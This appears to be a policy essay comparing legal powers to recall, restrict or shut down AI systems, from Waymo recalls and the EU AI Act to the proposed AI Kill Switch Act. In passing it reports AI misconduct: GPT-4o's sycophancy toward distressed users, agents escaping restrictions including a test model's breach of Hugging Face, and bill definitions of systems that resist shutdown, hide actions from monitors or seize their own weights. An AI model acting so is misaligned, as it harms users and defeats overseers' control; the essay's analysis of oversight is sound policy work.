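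Waymo can recall its software without anyone bringing in a car. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. That day the company changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from such roads. Four days later it decided to formally recall 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

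A second fault took longer to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some improvements. On 18 May seven more cars drove between traffic cones into active roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on a recall on 8 June, began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

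The new software didn't solve the problem. In November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had the power to respond because companies need a permit from the department to run driverless cars in the state. On 11 November it amended Waymo's permit to ban freeway driving. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the ban would stay until Waymo showed the department that it had taken effective corrective action.

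| Fault | Who acted first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into flood water, April | Waymo, the same day | A recall, with temporary restrictions until a final fix was ready |
| Entering freeway roadworks, May | Waymo, the next day | A recall and new software in all driverless cars within six weeks |
| Entering roadworks again and failing to stay stopped for police, November | The DMV, on 11 November | A pause on freeways everywhere, then two more recalls |

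Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets days after California's order, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo told Newsweek that nobody had been hurt in the Highway 101 incidents (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported the two recalls, which Waymo announced on 20 November. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays a lower count of 3,871, which is probably out of date because it matches the number in the June recall. Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed-lane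 fault.

In the spring, Waymo acted before either regulator, as one would expect when its own cars were at risk. In November, after the company's repair had failed, the DMV acted first. It banned the dangerous use and left Waymo to prove that the cars were safe, so it didn't need to identify the faulty software version or work out a fix.

Waymo is in a similar technical position to a company hosting a closed model. It owns every affected car, so it can change all of them itself. But developers don't need a permit to offer a chatbot in California, so the state has no permit to restrict.

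### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems much like other products that can be taken off the market. Its most demanding rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, even without an order to do so.

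Article 20 isn't in force yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. The law postponed the rules for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into other regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act is in force. When a national regulator (a "market surveillance authority") has good reason to think that an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the regulator must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A company that fails to do so can lose access to that country's market. The company can challenge the regulator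 in the national courts.

Until the high-risk rules apply, authorities can use Article 79 mainly to enforce the Act's prohibitions and its transparency rules. The amending law added two prohibitions, listed by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. An authority could probably order off the market another feature like the one Grok's users used on other people's photographs. No order under Article 79 is publicly known so far.

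Article 82 goes further: if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people, the authority must require the company to remove the danger. This could one day cover a system like Optum's, which did what its makers designed it to do, if a public health service used it to decide who receives care. But Article 82 also depends on the postponed definition of high risk.

Most chatbots aren't high-risk systems under the Act. The models behind them come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which only the European Commission can enforce, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, and the 2026 amendments expanded the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

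The Commission's strongest power over these models is in Article 93. In the AI Act Service Desk's text of *Article 93*, updated to 27 July 2026, the Commission may ask a provider to do any of three things "where necessary and appropriate":

- comply with certain duties, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU;
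- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The Commission can also demand documents beforehand and appoint independent experts to test the model, with access to its source code if necessary (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 92*). If the provider offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

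Oddly, Article 93 sets a more specific condition for asking a provider to reduce a risk than for asking it to withdraw the model, though the courts would presumably still expect strong reasons for a withdrawal. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026, and it has not announced any request under Article 93. A model as widely used as GPT-4o might pose a systemic risk if it encouraged delusions, but the Commission would need evidence about private conversations, and only OpenAI has most of that evidence.

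### Orders to delete models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. When a company has built a model on data it should not have had, the FTC has sometimes made it delete the model as well as the data.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about facial recognition and kept photographs after they closed their accounts | The photographs of people who had left, and facial recognition models built on users' pictures |
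| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' permission | The data and any algorithms built on it; WW also paid $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | A pharmacy chain's facial recognition wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters | Customers' images and any algorithms built on them |

The first two cases rest on the principle that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it obtained wrongly. That makes deletion a poor tool for correcting how a model behaves. Everalbum would have had to delete its models even if they had recognised every face perfectly, and this kind of order would not have applied to a harmful model built on lawfully obtained data.

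The Rite Aid case comes closer to a correction. The FTC said that false matches from the company's facial recognition system had led staff to follow customers, search them and accuse them of theft, and that the errors were more common in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It treated using the system without reasonable safeguards as unfair in itself, and banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

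A practice is legally unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC could therefore act against a harmful chatbot even if no law mentions the particular fault. This test is close to society's weighing of harms and benefits in the earlier model of a developer's decision.

The FTC has never tested its deletion power against a company that resisted. All three companies settled, but a company that fought an order could take it to a federal appeals court. Deletion would also be a much heavier penalty for a leading general-purpose model than for a facial recognition tool. Developers can't reliably remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, so they might have to destroy it and train a new one.

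The FTC's priorities also change with its commissioners. In 2024 it barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool that could generate fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation.

In 2026 the FTC subpoenaed two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in an investigation begun that summer, as CBS News confirmed in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands went out on 14 October and ran to more than 50 pages each, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). They cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify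 in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

A subpoena can force a company to hand over information but not to change a model. That information could be important, because outsiders have rarely been able to see what a company knew about a fault or when it knew. If the FTC finds a violation, it can sue or negotiate an order that requires changes.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority got ChatGPT taken offline in Italy in 2023. The GDPR, the European data protection law, lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data, and companies can appeal to a court. On 30 March, after a leak of users' data, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people.

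OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. The authority then set conditions for ending the order, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published clearer information about how it used data, given Europeans a way to object to training on their data, and begun asking new Italian users for their date of birth. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

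These changes affected the service around the model more than the model itself. The authority had also wanted people to be able to correct false statements about themselves, a GDPR right it had the legal power to enforce. OpenAI said correction was technically impossible at the time and offered to delete the information instead.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and how it trained its models. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to immediately stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation.

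DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it. The order did not change the model, and anyone could still download the weights. Blocking a service works best against a company that wants to stay in the country and is willing to negotiate, as OpenAI was.

Italy's competition authority, a separate regulator that also enforces consumer law, investigated whether DeepSeek was warning people clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek agreed to improve its warnings, and the authority made that promise binding. The change made users more likely to know about the problem but did not stop the chatbot from inventing facts.

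### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Neither of the main American state laws on advanced AI gives anyone the power to withdraw a model. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

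If a company's framework says it will withdraw a model in certain circumstances, the attorney general could penalise the company for breaking that promise. But the company writes the framework and can revise it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations. The version legislators first passed also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban. Federal proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act would go further than either state's law.

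An incident report can still lead to a correction if it alerts an official who has other powers. Both laws concern catastrophic risks, though, so a developer wouldn't have to report that its chatbot had slowly worsened one user's delusions.

### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

People who say a chatbot has harmed them can sue the company behind it for negligence or for selling a defective product. A court can award damages and order the company to change the product. No American court is known to have ordered a developer to retrain or withdraw a chatbot, but companies have made changes while facing such suits.

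The clearest example is Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after the death of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. More families sued, and regulators began asking questions. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It settled with Garcia and several other families two months later. The suits probably contributed to the restriction, but their influence cannot be separated from that of the regulators.

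When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, they asked the court for damages and for an order requiring the company to verify ChatGPT users' ages, provide parental controls and make ChatGPT end conversations about methods of self-harm. Within days, OpenAI promised parental controls, and it introduced them a month later. Because OpenAI made this change voluntarily, it can reverse it without asking the court.

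State attorneys general have more money than a family and can seek changes for everyone in the state. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had misled people about ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI and the state disputed which court should hear the case until a federal judge sent it back to Florida's courts in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

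On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wanted OpenAI to stop building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. According to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026), the request relied heavily on cases of agents escaping their restrictions. OpenAI had already paused training over one such incident, and it resumed three days after Florida filed. An injunction could have kept the pause in place until the court was satisfied.

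The request is very broad for a case about misleading consumers. Keeping children off ChatGPT would directly address the alleged harm to them, but halting the development of new models would not correct the model they use now. It would also require a county-level court in Florida to judge whether safeguards for the world's most advanced models were adequate.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also object to the chatbot's agreeable manner, which they say OpenAI designed to win users' trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children and wanted industry-wide policies (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

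The states hope to repeat their result against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures. The settlement corrects the product, and Meta can't simply drop the changes as it could if they were voluntary. But 42 attorneys general had begun the litigation in 2023, and a teenager who was 14 then would have been almost an adult by the time Meta settled.

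### Harmful but lawful behaviour, and who can start a case

A model can do harm without breaking any specific rule, as GPT-4o did when it flattered people in distress. Authorities can act against such behaviour only under broad standards, such as laws against unfair practices or unreasonable risks. The table shows which powers include such standards, and whether someone affected by the model can start the process.

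| Power | Who decides | Possible orders | How to challenge it | Reaches harm that breaks no specific rule? | Can an affected person start it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 (from December 2027) | The provider | None; the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall | No order to challenge | No | Can only report the fault |
| EU AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | National authority | Correct, withdraw or recall | National courts | Yes, for high-risk systems once those rules apply | Can complain, but can't insist on an investigation |
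| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Reduce a risk, restrict, withdraw or recall | EU courts | Yes, if the risk is systemic | No formal right |
| FTC Act | FTC commissioners | Change a practice, delete data and models | Federal appeals court | Yes, if the practice is unfair | Can complain, but the FTC need not act |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | Limit or ban data processing, delete data | National courts | No, only breaches of data protection law | Yes, and can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint |
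| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State courts, in suits by the attorney general | Fines | Higher state court | No | No |
| State consumer-protection suit | State court | Fines, changes to the product | Higher state court | Often, if the practice is unfair | Can complain to the attorney general |
| Private lawsuit | Judge or jury | Damages, changes to the product | Higher court | Yes, if the company was negligent or the product defective | Yes |
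| US vehicle safety law | NHTSA | Recall and repair | Federal court | Yes, if the safety risk is unreasonable | Yes, by a petition that NHTSA must answer |
| California driverless permit | DMV | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | Hearing, then state court | Yes, if the cars are unsafe | Can complain |

Most of the broadest powers belong to officials who can choose whether to use them. An affected person can require a response by filing a lawsuit, a GDPR complaint or a vehicle-defect petition. Of these, only a lawsuit covers what a chatbot says to people in general, and it is the most expensive to bring.

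The airline's passengers would have trouble even finding the right regulator. In the EU, the airline's chatbot isn't a high-risk system, and one company's vouchers are very unlikely to pose a systemic risk. In the United States, the FTC has no authority over airlines, so passengers would have to complain to the Department of Transportation.

They could also sue, as a Canadian passenger did after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him about C$800, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not order Air Canada to correct the chatbot, so the ruling did not directly protect later passengers from the same error.

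## Proposed mandates for public access to the levers

The US government used export law to withdraw Claude Fable 5 because Congress had never given it a power designed for AI models. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act to create one. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a reliable way of shutting down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The sponsors wrote in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill addressed the problems behind both the Fable order and OpenAI's Hugging Face incident that July.

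### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The details below come from a 13 July draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The version introduced ten days later has the same thresholds, reporting deadline and maximum fines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A large cloud provider could therefore qualify along with the developer, so an order about Claude could go to Amazon as well as Anthropic.

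The draft leaves unclear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to a whole product line. If it applies to each model, a new one would be exempt until at least the following January. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the government acted and had earned nothing the year before. If the test applies to the product line, Anthropic would probably have qualified.

The definition excludes developers that publish a model's weights without hosting the model, and it also excludes small hosts. The department would have to revise the definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so it might close part of this gap.

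Each covered company would have to be able to:

- stop the system from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's office said the bill would establish this graduated response, but the draft only requires officials to consider it. This provision is the only part of the draft that mentions returning to an earlier version, and the draft doesn't mention retraining.

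Companies would have 15 days to report a *covered incident*, which means one of four things:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

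None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could answer that the break-in happened outside the test because Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part. But OpenAI wasn't selling the model, so the revenue requirement would still be a problem. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, which may explain why it fits the incident badly.

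Under the bill's emergency clause, the Homeland Security secretary could issue an order only after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The clause wouldn't let the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe before an incident, although Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting it act on such a risk.

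An order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance by inspection or other forensic means. This verification improves on the Fable order, since outsiders can't see which version a company is running. The secretary would also have to send Congress the reasons for the order, but the draft sets no deadline for that report and no expiry date for orders.

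A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Applied to the Fable order of 12 June, these rules would have given Anthropic until 14 June to petition, the secretary until 19 June to reply, and Anthropic until 11 August to go to court. The government lifted the actual controls on 30 June, so a court would probably have had little time to rule.

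Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order, after a hearing. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, less than either maximum fine. One that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to shut down. The department could then ask the attorney general to sue.

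The draft bill would give a government official, but not the public, access to the levers. Only the company could use its appeal process. A customer who lost a service would have to rely on general administrative law, as Legion LegalTech did over Fable, and someone harmed by a model that officials had left running would have no right to an answer. Any nonpublic information that a company filed would be exempt from federal, state and local public records laws. The draft doesn't require even a public summary, though some secrecy is sensible because a report on how a model evaded its monitors could help others do the same.

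### The bill's prospects

The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new members arrive in January. If that fails, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed ability to shut models down, but the poll doesn't show whom they would trust to give the order.

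The Senate has been no quicker. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that the chance of action before the midterm elections had nearly disappeared. A day later Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, praised Senator Paul for blocking a separate bill.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken some of the public's existing powers. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws if they protect people better than the federal rules, but the text has not appeared. Lieu opposes any federal law that would prevent states from going further, and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

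### Other ways to open the levers

Some proposals would give outsiders information and leave the decision with the company. Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague legal phrases such as "material change" with three triggers based on what happens to the system:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores or refusals shift past a threshold, or a dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the system again in full |
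| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a filter, the router or a similar part | Log and disclose it by a deadline |

They would pair this with a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith, even if the company's terms forbid it. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company. This is one of the least burdensome reforms proposed, and it would help the researchers whom those terms now discourage. The triggers are harder to get right, partly because somebody has to decide which behaviours matter. Abraham and Bucknall accept that companies may tune their models to the fixed prompts, and suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some secret. They leave open-weight models for later work.

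A legal minimum notice period before a model is retired would turn developers' current promises into a duty. It would mainly help paying customers, and it would need an exception for harmful versions. The law would have to let someone other than the developer decide when the exception applied, because otherwise the developer could still choose whether to give notice.

*Escrow* would instead preserve old versions of models. In the software business, a neutral third party sometimes holds a supplier's source code and releases it to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. A similar body could hold the weights of retired models, along with their prompts and filters, so that investigators could rerun the models or a court could order one restored. The obvious drawback is that thieves would have another copy to steal. Homeland Security's power to make a company preserve its weights would serve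 part of the same purpose, but only after an incident.

Licensing would let the government decide whether a model can be released. Axios reported that Amodei's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. The power to reverse would matter most to the public, since many faults appear only after release. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) described a related proposal from six members of Congress for independent security audits by firms that a new Commerce Department official would accredit.

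Toner, the former OpenAI director, doubts that release is the right moment for the main check, because companies are in such a hurry to launch that any test required first is likely to be rushed. Toner would prefer that a technically capable agency assess each company's most capable models every quarter, whether or not they have been released, alongside outside audits and legal liability. Quarterly assessments would cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident, which the Kill Switch Act might not cover.

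None of these gives an ordinary person a way to start the process. A right to petition would. American vehicle safety law already includes one, and the agency must answer within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. A similar right for AI could let a support group for people with chatbot-related delusions ask an agency to investigate a model and get a reasoned reply. If it also covered companies that build on other companies' models, the consumer group that found the airline's chatbot pushing vouchers could use it too. The agency would need money and staff to answer petitions, and might want to require a minimum number of signatures or some evidence of harm.

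Citizens' panels have been tried more than most of these ideas. Anthropic had a panel of 1,000 Americans vote on rules for Claude, then trained an experimental model on the results. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. Public input can evidently produce a usable model, but Anthropic decided how much of that input to adopt.

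Cohen and Suzor add that companies tend to consult people briefly on narrow questions, such as one policy or an interface, and that it is hard to assemble a representative panel for a model that people use for almost everything. A law could require the company to publish a panel's recommendations and explain why it rejected any of them. This would be a small burden and would make it easier to notice if the company followed only the advice it liked.

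Public ownership would be the most far-reaching option. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model built with public money. Voters have at least an indirect say over such bodies. But Apertus has open weights, so its makers can't withdraw it, and owning one model gives the public no power over ChatGPT or Claude. A public model would mainly help by giving schools and agencies something else to use when they dislike a company's decisions.

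Almost none of these designs would work on downloaded copies of a model. The exception is a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) calls it the ultimate kill switch. It could shut off the hardware running any model, open or closed, but only on new chips with the lock built in.

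### Testing the designs on GPT-4o and Fable

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 probably wouldn't have been a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act. The nearest category is loss of control. A lawyer could argue that the model was pursuing users' approval, a goal OpenAI hadn't intended, but OpenAI's training had rewarded it for doing so. The New York Times found three deaths among the crises it linked to ChatGPT, well short of the Act's threshold of ten, and OpenAI disputes how far the chatbot caused them. Even if the company had recognised an incident on 27 April, when staff saw the problem, its report would not have been due until 12 May, about two weeks after the rollback.

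The bill fits the Fable bypass no better. Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, nobody is known to have used it in an attack, and Fable was answering its users' requests rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Officials might have argued that Fable had disobeyed Anthropic's instructions in a high-stakes setting, but the bill's exclusion for structured testing would probably have defeated that argument. They could then have used export law again, because the bill still allows that. The bill's text therefore does not seem to support the sponsors' statement that it addresses the Fable case.

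The other designs would have helped in different ways:

| Design | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Fable bypass, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural triggers | Notice of the change, if the fixed prompts tested for flattery; no duty to revert | Notice of the new filter, which Anthropic gave anyway |
| Protected benchmarking | Outsiders could measure flattery, but only in versions they could reach | Outsiders could repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models once Fable was back |
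| Minimum retirement notice | No effect on a rollback | Would need an exception for emergencies |
| Weights in escrow | Investigators could compare the update with the versions before it | Independent testers could examine Fable while it was offline |
| Power to block or reverse a release | Useful only if assessors looked for sycophancy | Could justify a withdrawal, once assessors had found an unacceptable risk |
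| Agency with quarterly assessments | Would probably miss a version that lasted days, but could catch its replacement | Staff would already know the model and could judge Amazon's report sooner |
| Right to petition | Too slow for the update itself; useful against later versions | Customers could demand the government's reasons |
| Citizens' panel | Could have made flattery a priority beforehand | Too slow |

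A faster way to stop the model would have made little difference in either case. OpenAI reverted its update within days without an order, and Anthropic disabled Fable a few hours after receiving one. With GPT-4o, the public had no way to find out that the restored version was also sycophantic, or to get someone to act on it. With Fable, the public had no published reasons, no independent tests and no deadline for the government to justify or end the withdrawal. Escrow, protected testing and a petition right address these gaps more directly than a kill switch does.

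The deadline for answering a petition would matter a great deal. If someone had complained about the restored GPT-4o on 1 May 2025, an agency with 120 days to reply could have waited until 29 August, three weeks after GPT-5 replaced it. A 30-day limit would have required an answer by the end of May, while the model was still ChatGPT's default. Thirty days is little time to gather evidence from private conversations, so the agency would also need the power to demand anonymised copies.

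### Objections to public control

Officials could plausibly use these powers against companies they dislike. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

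The best reply is that the government already has the power and uses it without rules. Rozenshtein made this complaint about the Fable order, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). A statute with defined triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court would be harder to abuse than a private letter. But this reply works only if the statute replaces the existing procedure. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official who couldn't show a covered incident could still send an export letter. Congress could fix this by making the new procedure the only way to withdraw a model from public use on safety grounds.

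Mistakes are likely even when officials act in good faith, because they have to decide before anyone understands the danger. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could lose a model they depend on. As with Fable, a short pause is easier to defend than a long one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a newly found flaw is dangerous, that a dangerous flaw would do $500 million of harm a day, and that switching the model off costs its users $20 million a day. The pause prevents an expected $50 million of harm a day, which is more than it costs. If two days of tests cut the chance to 1%, the expected benefit falls to $5 million a day, and each further day offline costs $15 million more than it saves.

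The figures are invented, but they show why an emergency order should expire after a few days unless officials produce new evidence. Under the Kill Switch Act, however, orders last indefinitely, and an order stands if the secretary ignores a petition. A better rule would let the order lapse unless a court confirmed it, which would also discourage officials from acting on a pretext.

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the University of Florida's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argue that a compulsory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without stopping a rogue AI. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. They are right that a switch is a tempting target for attackers, and that a system able to lock out its operators might also disable the switch. But the leading companies can already shut their models down, and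 under the bill the government would send them an order rather than operate a switch itself. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* calls for governments to have switches too, so they could stop several companies at once. That would save time in an emergency, but it would also make Bambauer and Nguyen's objection much stronger.

Others fear that public control will slow useful innovation. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replied that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust systems that someone can stop. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, though Beall offered no evidence. The burden would also depend on the design. Keeping a shutdown procedure ready is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue, but requiring a licence for every release could delay good models and favour companies that can afford large compliance teams. Quarterly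 reviews would let companies keep releasing models between reviews.

These laws can reach only closed models. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu cited unauthorised hacking by advanced closed-weight models as a reason to act quickly. As open models gain the same skills, strict rules for closed ones could push customers towards models nobody can recall.

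The most fundamental objection is that a government able to switch off any model would have too much power, particularly since it also uses the models. An administration could withdraw a chatbot that embarrassed it, or keep a better version for its own agencies. Leaving control entirely to a few companies also concentrates power, so Toner proposes giving full control to neither. For example, an agency could pause a model briefly, but a court would have to approve anything longer. Outsiders could demand an investigation, and the company would carry out the repair. Dividing the steps would cause delay, which is acceptable if the first pause is fast. Control would be much harder to divide if it relied on a licence built into every chip, because whoever issued the licence could stop a newspaper's private model as easily as a dangerous one.
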